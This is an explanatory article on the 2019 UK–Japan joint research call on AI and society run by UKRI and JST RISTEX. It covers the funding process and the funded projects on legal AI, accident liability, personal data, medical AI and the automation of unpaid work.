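# The 2019 UK–Japan joint call on artificial intelligence and society (UKRI and JST RISTEX)

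## Why the call was made and how it worked

The UKRI–JST Joint Call on Artificial Intelligence and Society was a research funding competition that British and Japanese public funders opened together in May 2019. They asked for proposals on how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect society and the economy, and accepted them only from teams with researchers in both countries. Of the 31 teams that applied, six won three years of funding and began work in January 2020. Two principal investigators led each team, one in Britain and one in Japan.

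The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) supplied the British money. Both belong to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for public research funding. UKRI (2021) describes them as the country's largest funders of research in their fields. The Japanese funder was the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public body that acted through its Research Institute of Science and Technology for Society (RISTEX), which dates from 2001. In its twentieth-anniversary booklet, RISTEX describes its work as research on social problems that draws on the natural sciences, the social sciences and humanities, and the experience of the people who face those problems.

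### HITE and najimi

RISTEX took part through its Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE) programme, which ran from April 2016 to early 2024 and funded 24 projects. The joint call was HITE's fourth and last. Jiro Kokuryo (國領二郎), a professor of policy management at Keio University, supervised the programme from the start. In its press release announcing the winners, reposted by Wired-Gov as *UK-Japanese projects to explore effects of AI on society and economy* (2020), UKRI wrongly called him chief director of RISTEX. He is not among the directors-general listed in RISTEX's own timeline. The release quotes him on how people and technology should live together, so a reader could mistake one supervisor's view for the institute's policy.

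RISTEX spent 2015 preparing the programme, while the Japanese media were full of talk about machines overtaking people. Its staff interviewed 72 experts and asked them to mark on a chart how much change they expected from AI and how hopeful they were about it. The answers differed widely, as Kokuryo (2020) reported in *人と情報技術の『なじんだ』社会の実現のための人文・社会科学*, a set of slides introducing HITE. He concluded in his final report on the programme, *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 事後評価用資料* (Kokuryo, 2023), that people still understood these technologies through competing images and metaphors, and that the benefits and risks were unclear. Expert assessment alone was not enough, and many kinds of people had to help decide what counted as a problem while the technology was still being developed.

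The programme's stated aim was a society in which people and information technology have *najimi*, a Japanese word for familiarity or natural fit. Kokuryo and his advisers declined to define it further. Instead, they required each applicant to define it in the proposal and asked each project team to define it again when the project ended. Kokuryo argued that people and societies change along with their machines, so fixing a picture of the ideal society in 2016 would have determined which problems the researchers could see. The drawback is that the programme set no target against which to measure finished projects.

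What HITE meant to leave behind was a "co-evolution platform": lasting forums, methods and trained people that would let technology and social institutions adjust to each other. In practice this meant spotting a technology's social effects early enough for its developers to change the design. It also meant helping the public, policymakers and company managers to understand the technology well enough to adapt. In JST's *「人と情報のエコシステム」研究開発領域 2019年度 公募要領* (2019), the Japanese guidelines for applicants to the joint call, Kokuryo broke the platform down into five kinds of output:

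- methods for feeding society's demands back into the development of information technology
- methods for raising people's literacy in it
- ways for policymakers and managers to adjust rules and organisations as it advances
- a platform for dialogue between technology and society
- concepts that both sides of that dialogue can share

HITE funded work on the problems that information technology might cause, not technology to solve social problems. Many applicants missed this distinction in the first year.

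### From a visit to a joint call

In December 2017 Tony McEnery, then acting chief executive of the ESRC, went to Japan to look for partners. The UK Science and Innovation Network, a British government service that promotes scientific ties abroad, arranged for him to meet funding agencies, ministries and universities. The network's account, *SIN Japan assists first ESRC-JST Joint Call*, gives the British reasoning. Joint British and Japanese papers in the social sciences, arts and humanities had far more impact than the world average, but there were only about 430 of them in five years. Britain also hoped to learn from Japan about automation and healthy ageing. AI was one of the shared interests that emerged from the visit.

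The ESRC and RISTEX then held a workshop in Tokyo on 27 September 2018, with seven researchers from Britain and ten from Japan. Each spoke for five minutes, followed by a panel and group work. The organisers already had joint funding in mind and used the day to look for a common agenda. The themes of the 2019 call emerged from this workshop.

Meanwhile, the two British councils had set up separate networking grants to help British and Japanese researchers in any branch of the social sciences and humanities find each other. They made 49 awards of up to £50,000. The UK Science and Innovation Network presents these grants, like the joint call, as the outcome of the visit and the workshop. The grants, however, could have resulted from the visit but not the workshop. According to the Japan Foundation's *ESRC-AHRC UK-Japan SSH Connections grants* (2018), applications opened on 17 July 2018 and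 closed on 27 September, the day of the workshop. The cost of the scheme is also uncertain. The network put it at £2 million, but the ESRC had put it at £1.5 million when announcing the scheme in January 2019. The funders cited the scheme's popularity as evidence that researchers wanted to work together.

On the Japanese side, the call required extending HITE. Kokuryo told applicants in the JST guidelines that the programme's calls had been due to end in 2018. He said they were reopened because the impact of AI and internet-connected devices had begun to show in earnest and because international cooperation had become important. RISTEX normally runs programmes for six years but gave HITE eight. The British funders wanted more joint research with Japan and saw AI as a promising subject. HITE already had a subject and a vocabulary, both three years old, which its organisers wanted to try abroad.

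### What the funders asked for

The two sides agreed on an English text, which JST printed in its Japanese guidelines. The text sets out three themes and lists possible questions under each.

The first theme was the effect of AI on individuals and society, including happiness and wellbeing. Applicants could ask how AI will change relations between people, whether the individual or the collective owns data, or whether legal and market systems can go on assuming "autonomous and responsible individuals". They could also check old predictions about the future.

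The second area was work, skills and education. The funders wanted to know which people, including vulnerable groups, gain or lose from an AI-driven economy, how AI will change the balance between work and leisure, and what schools and employers should teach once AI is common.

The third theme, transparency, responsibility, governance and ethics, covers where responsibility lies when a machine takes over a task, how to build trust in AI, and whether gender and racial bias in algorithms damages schools, hospitals and government. The suggested means of building trust include art and culture as well as laws and institutions. The list is so broad that few proposals on AI and society could have fallen outside it. It also reflects when it was written. Kokuryo noted in 2023 that HITE made its last call in 2019 and never asked for projects on generative AI.

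Proposals had to be based mainly in the social sciences, arts and humanities, with most of the work within the remits of the ESRC and the AHRC. The funders wanted these disciplines to be "an integral part of the process in developing and exploring AI systems". They also strongly encouraged applicants to bring in other fields and to work with policymakers, businesses, charities and the public.

The funders also encouraged direct comparison of the two countries. They argued in the call text that Britain and Japan are alike in economic development and in having a long democratic tradition, but differ in culture, in how they organise innovation and divide up the labour market, and in how businesses and careers work. In public debate, they wrote, people in Japan commonly discuss AI as a help for an ageing society, while people in Britain more often discuss it as a threat to jobs.

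The text offers no evidence for that last contrast, and HITE's history makes it less clear. Kokuryo lists the 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that computers put 47% of American jobs at risk among the events that prompted the programme. By 2018 HITE was funding a large study of AI and the Japanese labour market. The difference is probably one of emphasis. It is still a fair reason to compare the two countries, since a comparison is better when they put the same technology to different uses.

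### What HITE added

JST (2019) went beyond the agreed text in its own notice of the call. It wrote that earlier work in the field had revealed differences in thinking, rooted in "Western modernism" and in Japanese tradition, about the autonomy of human behaviour and the relationship between people and machines. HITE wanted the joint projects to study these differences and develop ways of governing technology that both sides could accept.

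The reasoning behind the notice was roughly that modern institutions assume a morally autonomous person controls an artefact and answers for what it does. Networked machines that learn after they leave the factory weaken that assumption, because no single person fully controls them. Kokuryo drew a cultural conclusion from this in his slides of January 2020. He suggested that people in Europe and America see a robot either as a tool under human control or as a killer, and tend to set artificial things against nature, while people in Japan see it as a friend and tend to place artefacts and nature in the same network. He hoped that najimi would carry this outlook to the British side. In *Comments from Jiro Kokuryo, supervisor, on project adoption* (2020), he wrote of considering technology and humans "in conviviality, rather than in hostility".

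The evidence is weaker than the word "revealed" implies. The slide on robots relies on a single 2004 article by Frédéric Kaplan. Another slide, on Western and Japanese views of the person, comes from an earlier HITE project on wellbeing, and its caption labels the difference a hypothesis. The legal part of the argument came from a discussion among three HITE projects, in psychology, law and philosophy. The participants criticised criminal law based on modern Western ideas of free will and control, and were looking for a replacement for use in Japan. Britain is only one part of the West, and if Japanese law is already based on Western modernism, the two outlooks do not correspond to the two countries.

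The contrast is best read as a premise that the projects could test. Surveys, interviews and comparisons of legal doctrine in both countries could show whether people's attitudes to machines differ by nationality at all, or more by age, occupation and experience of the technology. The call did not require anyone to accept the premise, which is reflected only faintly in the agreed English text, in the question about autonomous and responsible individuals.

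### From application to decision

The call opened on 8 May 2019 and closed at noon on 17 July. Each team's Japanese principal investigator applied through the Japanese government's online system, and its British one applied through UKRI's. The funders would not consider a project if either application was missing. Each funder paid its own country's researchers.

A British team could ask for £360,000 to £500,000 over three years. A Japanese team could expect about ¥10 million a year, including ¥7.7 million for direct costs (research spending excluding the host institution's overhead). At 2019 exchange rates, ¥10 million was around £70,000, so the British half of a project had roughly twice the money of the Japanese half. Some of the gap was due to accounting differences. For example, JST's grants could not cover principal investigators' salaries. The funders told assessors not to comment on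 such differences.

At a briefing for Japanese applicants Kokuryo (2019), in *人と情報のエコシステム（HITE）*, named six criteria:

- relevance to the call
- originality and likely contribution to knowledge
- research design, work plan and team
- value for money
- knowledge exchange, impact and outputs
- strength of the international collaboration

The full guidelines have a seventh heading, on ethics, which also covers plans for storing and sharing data. Under the collaboration heading, assessors had to consider what each country's team added to the other's and whether the division of work was "truly collaborative". They also had to consider whether the proposal compared the two countries and how valuable the comparison was. Kokuryo told applicants that the most important sentence of the call for HITE was the one about building a platform for sustained dialogue between researchers and others, leading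 eventually to practical use and policy recommendations.

Each side first assessed the proposals in its usual way. JST reviewed them on paper and then interviewed the Japanese principal investigators. UKRI also reviewed them on paper, but took written responses from the British principal investigators instead of interviewing them. Both sets of results went to a joint board in London, which made the final choice.

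Each country sent four assessors and a chair. Simon Collinson of the University of Birmingham chaired for Britain, with Jan Noyes (Bristol), Bridgette Wessels (Glasgow), Neil Pollock (Edinburgh) and Rebecca Williams (Oxford) as assessors. Yuko Harayama, an emeritus professor of Tohoku University, chaired for Japan. Her four assessors all came from HITE's management: Kokuryo, his deputy Hideaki Shiroyama, and the advisers Hitoshi Matsubara and Yuko Murakami. HITE's aims were therefore strongly represented on the panel, even though the agreed text barely mentions them.

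JST took 29 of the 31 applications to interview, and all 29 went on to the board in London, so the national stages mostly ranked proposals rather than eliminating them. The board funded six, or 19% of the original applications. That was a higher success rate than in HITE's earlier calls, which funded 9% of full project proposals in 2016, 11% in 2017 and 14% in 2018. This call drew fewer applications, though, and every applicant first had to find a partner abroad.

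### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the size of the call differ, mostly because they date from different times. Before the launch, the *Pre-call Announcement* passed on by ISBE, a British small-business research body, gave £2 million from Britain and ¥120 million from Japan for five to seven projects. By the launch, the Japanese sum had risen to ¥180 million, with up to ¥30 million for each project, according to RESEARCHconnect's *UKRI-JST Launch Joint Call on Artificial Intelligence and Society*. The new sum matches the guidelines' plan to give about six projects ¥10 million a year each for three years, while the old one would have covered only two years.

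UKRI announced £2 million for the British teams but later awarded £2.4 million. The money came from its Fund for International Collaboration, which had also funded the networking grants. The increase most likely covered a sixth project. The limit of £500,000 per team referred to "full economic cost", a British accounting measure that includes overheads as well as the direct costs of research, and UKRI commonly pays only part of it. In a call on AI that the ESRC ran with Canada the same year, UKRI's share was 80%, according to the University of Cambridge's *Canada-UK Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019). At that rate, £2 million covers five projects of the maximum size and £2.4 million covers six. This is an inference, as UKRI's announcement gives no reason for the increase.

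### The six projects

The table lists the winning projects by the titles in UKRI's release, as reposted by Wired-Gov, without subtitles. The English and Japanese titles do not always match. For example, the Japanese title of the liability project refers to a "multi-species" society, while the English subtitle uses "multi-agent".

| Project | Subject | UK leader | Japanese leader |
|---|---|---|---|
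| Legal Systems and Artificial Intelligence | AI in judicial decisions | Simon Deakin, University of Cambridge | Mihoko Sumida, Hitotsubashi University |
| Rule of Law in the Age of AI | Liability for accidents involving people and AI | Phillip Morgan, Cardiff University | Tatsuhiko Inatani, Kyoto University |
| PATH-AI | Personal data and trust across cultures | David Leslie, The Alan Turing Institute | Hiroshi Nakagawa, RIKEN |
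| Ensuring the Benefits of AI in Healthcare for All | Patients' and professionals' say in medical AI | Jane Kaye, University of Oxford | Beverley Anne Yamamoto, Osaka University |
| The Future of Unpaid Work | Automation of housework and care | Ekaterina Hertog, University of Oxford | Nobuko Nagase, Ochanomizu University |
| Emotional AI in Cities | Machines that read emotions | Andrew McStay, Bangor University | Peter Mantello, Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University |

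## The three projects on law, liability and personal data

Three of the six teams worked on legal questions: whether computers can decide court cases, who should be held responsible for an accident that a person and a machine cause together, and who should control personal data. Their results also bear on Kokuryo's premise that Western and Japanese people think differently about machines. After each project ended, a JST panel led by Kokuryo published an evaluation of its results. The panel credited the liability and data projects with "sufficient results" and the project on courts with "certain results", a weaker grade.

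### Legal Systems and Artificial Intelligence

Simon Deakin's team at Cambridge and Mihoko Sumida's at Hitotsubashi asked how far a computer could take over a judge's work and where the law should stop it. They planned to build models of legal reasoning from British judgments first, then compare the results with Japan. According to *Legal Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, JST's English outline of the project, Japan had to come second because people there take fewer disputes to court, which leaves fewer judgments to learn from, and because the courts had digitised less of their material.

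The Cambridge team finished its collection of judgments, the Cambridge Law Corpus, in the summer of 2023. It holds more than 250,000 decisions of British courts and tribunals, most of them from this century and the oldest from the sixteenth. The corpus is an output of the joint call, according to *Legal Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, the project page at Cambridge's Centre for Business Research. British judgments usually name the people involved, so the team gives access only to researchers at universities and similar institutions, who must agree not to identify anyone in their research. The team has used the corpus to find the sentences that state a case's outcome, to sort cases by topic and to predict results.

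The Cambridge researchers are wary of such predictions. In published studies, a model is typically given one part of a judgment, such as the facts, and predicts the result stated in another part. But judges already know the result when they write up the facts, and their wording may give it away. A high score may therefore show only that the model can pick up hints in the judge's wording, which isn't available to a lawyer advising a client before trial.

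Deakin and his colleague Christopher Markou also edited a book of essays, *Is Law Computable?* (2020). Their own chapter, *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (2021), discusses the idea of a "legal singularity", a future point at which computers could settle any legal question. They credited the joint call, the Leverhulme Trust and an ESRC research centre.

Sumida's side ran the experiment that came closest to comparing legal systems by computer. They needed a rule that courts in several countries apply, and chose *forum non conveniens*, which lets a court turn a case away because a court in another country is better placed to hear it. Sumida (2023) reported to JST, in *法制度と人工知能*, that Hitotsubashi worked with Court Correct, a London legal technology company, on 215 Japanese, 776 British and 1,597 American judgments.

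In the first of the work's three steps, Keisuke Takeshita, a specialist in cross-border disputes, defined 20 items to record about each case, including the court's conclusion, the location of the evidence and the burden on the defendant of fighting the case in Japan.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to 77 hand-labelled Japanese cases. This statistical model gives each factor a weight for how strongly it favours one outcome or the other. The defendant's burden in Japan had the largest weight, −1.50, while the plaintiff's burden of suing abroad had a weight of +1.25. These signs make sense if a positive weight favours keeping the case in Japan. If a factor is either present or absent, a weight of −1.50 means that its presence cuts the odds to about 22% of what they would otherwise be (e^−1.50 ≈ 0.22). The figures are rough because the team estimated 18 weights from 77 cases.

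Finally, the researchers chose eight questions, had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 answer them for judgments from all three countries, and compared its answers with those of human readers. GPT-4 was accurate on some questions but poor at locating the evidence and at identifying whether the judge thought each side's burden was heavy, medium or light. The two burdens have two of the three largest weights in the regression, so GPT-4 was unreliable on some of the most important information.

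The experiment also showed that British and American judges seldom discussed how heavy a party's burden was, while Japanese judges did not consider whether the state had an interest in the case. Even where courts share a rule, their judgments record different things, which makes it harder to use a model from one country in another. Sumida described these results as interim.

Her team had no AI specialist at the start and had expected its British partners to come and help with the Japanese data. Instead, Jon Crowcroft of Cambridge introduced the team to Hiroaki Yamada of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, who already had a separate JST grant to work on predicting disputes. The team and Yamada had 41 legal experts label 3,477 Japanese judgments covering 7,978 tort cases (civil claims for harm), chosen with online defamation and invasion of privacy in mind. The dataset belongs to both grants,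 and it greatly eased the shortage of Japanese data that had shaped the original plan.

The teams also held workshops on AI and the future of work, in Tokyo in early 2020 and in Cambridge in March 2023. They invited the same kinds of people to both, including lawyers, managers and trade unionists. But ChatGPT came out between the two workshops, so differences in participants' expectations could reflect the date as much as the country. At Cambridge, just over 30 experts warned that automated handling of workplace disputes could leave workers with less information than their employers and nobody to represent them. Each team turned its scenarios into an animated film. The Japanese team then surveyed 1,200 members of the public who had watched its film, but lacked the time and money for a British survey.

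Sumida and Felix Steffek of Cambridge turned an online course for about 100 students into a book, *リーガルイノベーション入門* (2022), an introduction to what they call legal innovation. Sumida complained that Japanese legal scholars mostly study foreign law for lessons and seldom propose strategies of their own. An English version followed, including a conversation on AI and dispute resolution (Steffek and Sumida, 2025, in *Dispute Resolution Transformed by Technology*).

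The project had promised an ethical guide to AI in dispute resolution. Steffek presented its principles in December 2023. He argued that the use of AI is justified if it fits the interests of the people affected, and that one person's interests must give way where they harm another's. The Centre for Business Research lists the guidelines among the project's work, but Sumida acknowledged that the team had not published a guide or policy recommendations.

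In JST's evaluation of the project (2024), the panel praised the dataset and the wide range of activities, but found that the project had left its opening question, about the line that machines must not cross, for later research. The panel also asked whether people in a dispute would accept a quick automated ruling, noting that some want a fast and cheap result while others need time for their feelings to settle.

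### Rule of Law in the Age of AI

Phillip Morgan's team at Cardiff and Tatsuhiko Inatani's at Kyoto studied accidents involving people and AI-equipped machines. The project's Japanese title uses "multi-species", an anthropological term for how humans and other living things shape the world together, which Inatani extended to autonomous machines. The British title uses "multi-agent", which has a similar meaning but doesn't imply that the machines are alive.

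JST's English outline, *Rule of Law in the Age of AI*, starts from the premise that British and Japanese liability law both rely on the idea of the autonomous person, so Kokuryo's contrast does not distinguish the two legal systems. Inatani still hoped to find an alternative in Japanese culture, especially in an aesthetic tradition that treats the boundary between oneself and the world as fluid.

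An imaginary accident illustrates his argument. A car drives itself while its owner watches the road, ready to take over. After months without a mistake, the car fails to detect a pedestrian, and the owner brakes too late.

One option is to hold the car's owner liable for not paying attention. But people are bad at spotting things that rarely happen, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Inatani's group found in an experiment that the better a machine performs, the harder it is for its user to manage the risks that remain. Owners would therefore be liable for failing to keep up a level of attention that the car makes difficult.

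Another option is to hold the designer liable for failing to foresee both the car's error and its effect on the owner. Inatani (2023), in *マルチ・スピーシーズ社会における法的責任分配原理*, considered this equally impossible for a system that keeps learning. He argued that if the law punishes people for what they could not have prevented, drivers will stop using such machines and companies will stop making them.

A third possibility is to make the car itself a legal person. An earlier HITE project, in which Inatani also took part, concluded that this was premature, according to JST's evaluation of that project (2021).

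Inatani's team proposed treating the accident as a failure of the whole system, which includes the car, its owner, its maker and the rules they follow. The law would keep adjusting the technology and people's behaviour as evidence came in. This approach, known as agile governance, requires a country to reform its regulations, penalties and liability rules together. After the accident, investigators would consider what to change in the car, the owner's task and the rules, instead of looking for one person to punish.

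The JST panel raised the main objection in its evaluation of the liability project (2024). It warned of moral hazard, meaning that developers may take less care if they expect to be able to fix problems afterwards. Companies also keep their algorithms secret, which makes it hard to hold them to account. A possible reply, based on Inatani's argument, is that the threat of punishment cannot make developers prevent what they cannot foresee, and may drive useful machines off the market. This reply covers only unforeseeable accidents, and developers can foresee many faults. A system that learns from accidents also depends on companies disclosing what went wrong, so the proposal needs a duty to disclose, with penalties for hiding evidence.

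The researchers had planned to test people in driving simulators but moved online because of the pandemic. They worked with Cardiff to compare how British and Japanese people assign blame after a self-driving car has an accident. British participants pointed to a few fairly clear causes, while Japanese participants also pointed to less obvious ones and expressed more blame in total. Inatani linked this difference to earlier research contrasting analytic thinking in "the West" with holistic thinking in "the East". He saw a danger that the British might fail to deal with risks that arise from the system as a whole, and that the Japanese might use hindsight to condemn someone too harshly.

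This is the three projects' most direct evidence on Kokuryo's premise, and it supports only part of that premise. The countries did differ, but if people in Japan see robots as friends, one might expect them to be more forgiving, unless their anger was aimed at the manufacturers. A survey of this kind also cannot show that philosophy or tradition caused the difference, since news coverage and experience of the technology could also explain it.

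About 3,000 people answered another questionnaire, which asked them to imagine self-driving cars arriving on Japanese roads within a year. Older people were more likely to rule out using one. Trust in the technology hardly varied with age, and most answers were near the middle of the scale.

In a further experiment, participants played a repeated game against a person, a robot or a computer. In each round both players chose either to ask for a lot or to give way. If both asked for a lot they paid a fine, if both gave way they got nothing, and if only one asked for a lot that player won money. The researchers rigged the game so that the participant always lost, then asked whose fault it was. Participants blamed a human opponent more than a machine, whether the machine looked like a robot or a computer. The researchers concluded in *Scientific Reports* in 2023 that people had not expected machines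 to give way. If the same holds on the road, people may blame a driver more than a car that contributed equally to an accident, though losing a game is very different from a fatal crash.

Inatani had also wanted a mathematical model of how laws shape behaviour. He thinks of an institution as a set of shared beliefs that people form by watching what others do and what the law punishes. On this view, a court that always looks for one guilty person teaches the public to see accidents as one person's fault. The team tried simulations with assumed values for factors such as people's tolerance of unexpected behaviour from a machine, but lacked the experimental data for a model that could predict a policy's effects.

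The project had more success with policymakers. Inatani was already on an economy ministry panel on governance in December 2019, before the project began, so neither his seat nor the panel's first draft report resulted from the call. But the panel's third report, published in August 2022, cites one of the project's papers on liability, and Japan's Digital Agency has made agile governance one of its principles. The citation shows that Inatani's ideas reached policymakers, but because he was on the panel, it doesn't show that independent experts had tested them. His record of the grant lists seven papers and three books.

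The JST panel was impressed by this influence and by the comparison of blame, but found that the team had not yet worked out its principles for dividing liability or turned them into concrete legislation.

### PATH-AI

David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute, studied privacy, agency (people's control over what happens to them and their data) and trust. The project's Japanese title refers to a way of achieving all three "beyond culture".

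Nakagawa (2022), in *PATH－AI*, gave one of the fuller definitions of najimi. An AI system has najimi if it is ethical and useful, and if people feel no aversion to it and feel that it is part of themselves. Trust comes after najimi. The team also distinguished trust from trustworthiness, since people can trust a system that does not deserve it. Nakagawa's definition leaves the same gap, because a system could feel like part of its user while serving the company that built it.

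To deal with this, he proposed a personal AI agent, a program that acts for one person in dealings with companies that want their data. JST's *PATH-AI*, an English outline, describes the agent as managing the conditions on which companies may use the data. For example, a customer might tell the agent which kinds of company may see their location history and for what purpose. When a shop requests the history, the agent compares the request with those instructions and agrees, refuses or asks for different terms. The customer would not have to read and accept each company's terms separately.

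Under the plan described in Kokuryo's 2020 slides, people would entrust their data to an agent as healthy adults, but also in childhood and old age, when they cannot manage it well themselves, and after death. Each stage raises a different legal problem. For a child, the law would have to specify who instructs the agent and when control passes to the child. For an older person losing mental capacity, it would have to specify whether earlier instructions still bind the agent and who may change them.

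The hardest case is an agent that keeps acting after the person it represents dies, because data protection law in both countries covers only living people and a human agent's authority normally ends when the person who gave it dies. Such a digital agent would need a new legal basis, and rules on what heirs may see and who pays if it releases something it should have kept private. Nakagawa compared his agents to the avatars in a Japanese government project led by Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist known for building lifelike androids.

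To learn how people in the two countries see AI, the teams asked about three technologies: apps that warn of contact with someone who has Covid-19, chatbots for medical diagnosis, and robots that talk to people in care. They ended with questions about AI in general and put them to both experts and the public. James Wright of the Turing Institute drafted the questions, and he and Nakagawa adapted them to each country, according to RIKEN's *PATH－AI*, an introduction to the survey.

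The British team interviewed people, while the Japanese team used a web questionnaire with fixed choices and space for written answers. People tend to explain their doubts at greater length to an interviewer than on a form. Differences between the two sets of answers may therefore reflect the method as well as the country, so the survey cannot show how much trust in AI differs between the two countries.

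JST's evaluation of PATH-AI (2023) counts 12 strands of research by Nakagawa's team, including work on AI in surgery, in courts and in government decisions. The researchers examined Japan's contact-tracing app, COCOA, and the NHS app used in England and Wales. They also used a theory of joint attention, which concerns what happens between two people when they look at the same thing, to explore cultural differences in how people relate to robots. In another strand, they compared governing AI by law with governing it by "architecture", meaning technical design that makes some actions possible and others impossible.

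The JST panel thought most highly of the work on personal agents and expected it to influence both companies and policy. It noted that the team's findings had already reached government panels on AI and the metaverse. Nakagawa had belonged to one of the AI panels since 2018, so his access to it did not come from the call.

The panel was less satisfied with the project's central comparison. It could not tell whether Japanese attitudes to AI were distinctive or what to do about cultural differences, and it found no clear conclusion on how to get "beyond culture". The 12 strands remained largely separate, and the team tended to treat AI as a single thing. The panel asked for closer work between the two countries on these questions and for a checklist that developers and users could apply to their own systems.

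## The three projects on healthcare, housework and emotion recognition

The other three teams studied AI where most people are likely to encounter it, such as in hospitals, homes, shops and offices. They relied mainly on surveys and group discussions, so they were better able than the lawyers to find out whether people in Britain and Japan think differently about machines.

### Ensuring the Benefits of AI in Healthcare for All

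Jane Kaye's team at Oxford and Beverley Anne Yamamoto's at Osaka wanted patients to have a say in medical AI while hospitals were still deciding how to use it. They set out to design an "engagement platform", a lasting arrangement through which patients, the public, medical staff and developers could discuss new systems. Each team worked with its own university's hospital. Osaka's hospital was part of a Japanese government scheme for "AI Hospitals", and according to Kokuryo's 2020 slides, several people who ran the scheme there were also on Yamamoto's team. This gave the researchers good access, but it also meant that some of them had a stake in the technology's success.

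Each team began by setting up a patient and public involvement panel, a group of non-specialists who advise researchers throughout a study. British medical researchers do this routinely and have standard ways of recruiting. Fourteen people showed interest in the Oxford panel. The team interviewed ten and chose six, four of them patients with long-term illnesses. Most of the six had done similar work before.

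Japan has few such panels, so the Osaka team adapted Oxford's leaflets and consent forms, then advertised at the hospital, through patient groups and online. The team accepted all eleven applicants, one of whom later withdrew. Seven had never taken part in research. Yamamoto (2023) explained in *ヘルスケアにおける AI の利益をすべての人々にもたらすための市民と専門家の関与による持続可能なプラットフォームの設計* that money also affected panel size. British guidance recommends fairly high payments to members, which limited Oxford to six. Osaka paid less and hoped that a larger panel would be more varied.

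The Osaka panel met online seven times between January 2021 and December 2022. At the first meeting, a doctor described what the hospital was developing, including speech recognition for medical records and an on-screen avatar to help doctors communicate with patients. Members asked who would be responsible if an AI system got something wrong. One argued that it was fair to compare an AI system's mistakes with the number doctors already make. The panel later commented on the scenarios for the project's focus groups and on its analysis of posts on Twitter.

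The panel's own views come mostly from two workshops in early 2021. Working in three groups, members wrote their hopes and concerns on virtual sticky notes, then sorted them into titled clusters. *Perspectives on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Katirai, Yamamoto et al., 2023) groups the results into 12 themes. The most common hope (13% of the notes) was for better-run hospitals, less routine work for staff and less severe shortages of doctors in remote areas. The most common concern (12%) was that AI would change medicine for the worse. Doctors might rely on it too much, and patients might find its decisions hard to question. One member observed that doctors avoid speaking in absolutes and feared that AI would use them. Another imagined a system suddenly recommending surgery to an unprepared patient.

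Members disagreed about how AI would affect inequality. Some thought it would bring good care to remote areas, while others expected the best systems to end up in large hospitals and draw even more patients there.

Katirai and colleagues counted 55 hopes and 52 concerns and called the panel's view balanced. Yamamoto's report to JST gives 51 hopes and 57 concerns from the same workshops and calls the view slightly negative. Neither label means much, because the panel had only 11 people and those who wrote more notes had more effect on the totals. The notes are more useful as a list of things for a hospital to address.

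The Oxford panel worried more about algorithms that repeat and reinforce social prejudice, while the Osaka panel worried more about gaps between regions and between hospitals. Yamamoto suggested that this could reflect differences in culture or healthcare, but also the British members' greater experience of such panels. The two workshops also used different methods, so the contrast is only a lead for further research.

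A later stage of the project could have tested it. The researchers planned to collect 40 to 50 statements about medical AI from both countries and ask people to rank them by importance, a method called Q-sort. People who rank the statements similarly probably share values. The Japanese results showed two types of people, one cautious about medical AI and one keen on it. The British team could not carry out this stage, so the project could not compare the two countries' values.

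The researchers recommend that hospitals and developers involve patients in designing and overseeing AI systems, and keep doing so as the technology changes. They argue that AI should add to the skills of medical staff and not replace them. With the panel's help, they made discussion cards for other people to use when talking about medical AI.

The JST panel judged the project's results "sufficient" overall and called the platform an excellent model of what HITE wanted to create. It was less sure how far others could replicate the platform. The evaluators thought Osaka had been lucky in its members, who included leaders of patient groups and were willing to study the subject in their own time. Another hospital might not find such people, and if it invited patients at random, it would have to spend more on teaching and persuading them. The evaluators asked for written guidance on choosing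 members, setting topics and running meetings. The team had already planned guidance for other hospitals, according to its 2022 progress report to JST.

The evaluators also found much of the discussion hypothetical. They would have liked to know which explanations actually eased patients' worries.

### The Future of Unpaid Work

Ekaterina Hertog's team at Oxford and Nobuko Nagase's at Ochanomizu University asked how much housework and care could be automated, as Frey and Osborne had asked about paid jobs. The answer matters more in Japan, where women do most of this work and the working-age population is shrinking fast. In the time-use surveys that the teams compared, more than half of British men and 15% of Japanese men did some cooking.

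The teams divided unpaid work into 17 tasks and asked 65 experts in the two countries to estimate the share of time that automation would save on each task within five and ten years. The experts were academic scientists and engineers, company engineers, and business specialists such as venture capitalists, and the teams made a point of including women. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer once, see the group's results and the reasons behind the most unusual answers, and can then revise their own. The two rounds took place in 2020 and 2021.

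On average, the experts expected that within ten years automation would save 39% of the time spent on housework and care. The figure was 44% for housework alone and 28% for care. Shopping had the highest figure, and most kinds of childcare were near the bottom. Nagase (2023), in *AI 等テクノロジーと世帯における無償労働の未来*, reported that British men expected more automation than British women, but Japanese men expected less than Japanese women. Company engineers accounted for much of the Japanese men's lower forecasts. The figures for each task in a summary by Ochanomizu University (2023) average about 36% for the Japanese experts and 42% for the British.

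Nagase suspected that men who do little housework don't know what it involves or see a market for automating it. In an interview before the survey, a Japanese woman engineer had wondered whether customers would pay for what mothers had always done for free. Nagase feared that low expectations would hold back development. But the engineers may have known more about the obstacles, and it's not possible to tell from the survey which explanation is right.

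#### Who would use the machines

Experts can predict what a machine might do but not whether people will want it, so the teams asked the public in both countries whether they would use technology that saved as much time as the experts predicted. Nearly 25,000 people aged 20 to 74 answered in Japan. Younger people were keener than older people in both countries, but the difference was larger in Britain, where young people were keener than in Japan and older people were less keen.

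This fits poorly with Kokuryo's premise. If a Japanese tradition of treating robots as friends made people more willing to have them at home, one would expect young people to be more willing too. Attitudes also depended on the task. British women were especially reluctant to automate childcare, while Japanese women were especially interested in help caring for elderly relatives.

Nagase had expected more resistance in Japan, because mothers there do so much of the work. She later guessed that people who carry a heavy burden may quickly abandon old ideas about it once they have an alternative. In Japan, attitudes to family care of the elderly had changed that way within 20 years.

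Her team also ran experiments with about 5,000 people in each. Participants read about an imaginary household and chose whether to do a task themselves, leave it to their spouse, use a robot or app, or hire someone. The researchers varied each spouse's pay and working hours, as well as the price and productivity of the alternatives. People chose the robot more often when it was cheaper or when they or their spouse earned more. For cleaning, a rise in the robot's price deterred women over a third more than it deterred men. But well-paid wives were no more likely than well-paid husbands to keep doing the cleaning themselves.

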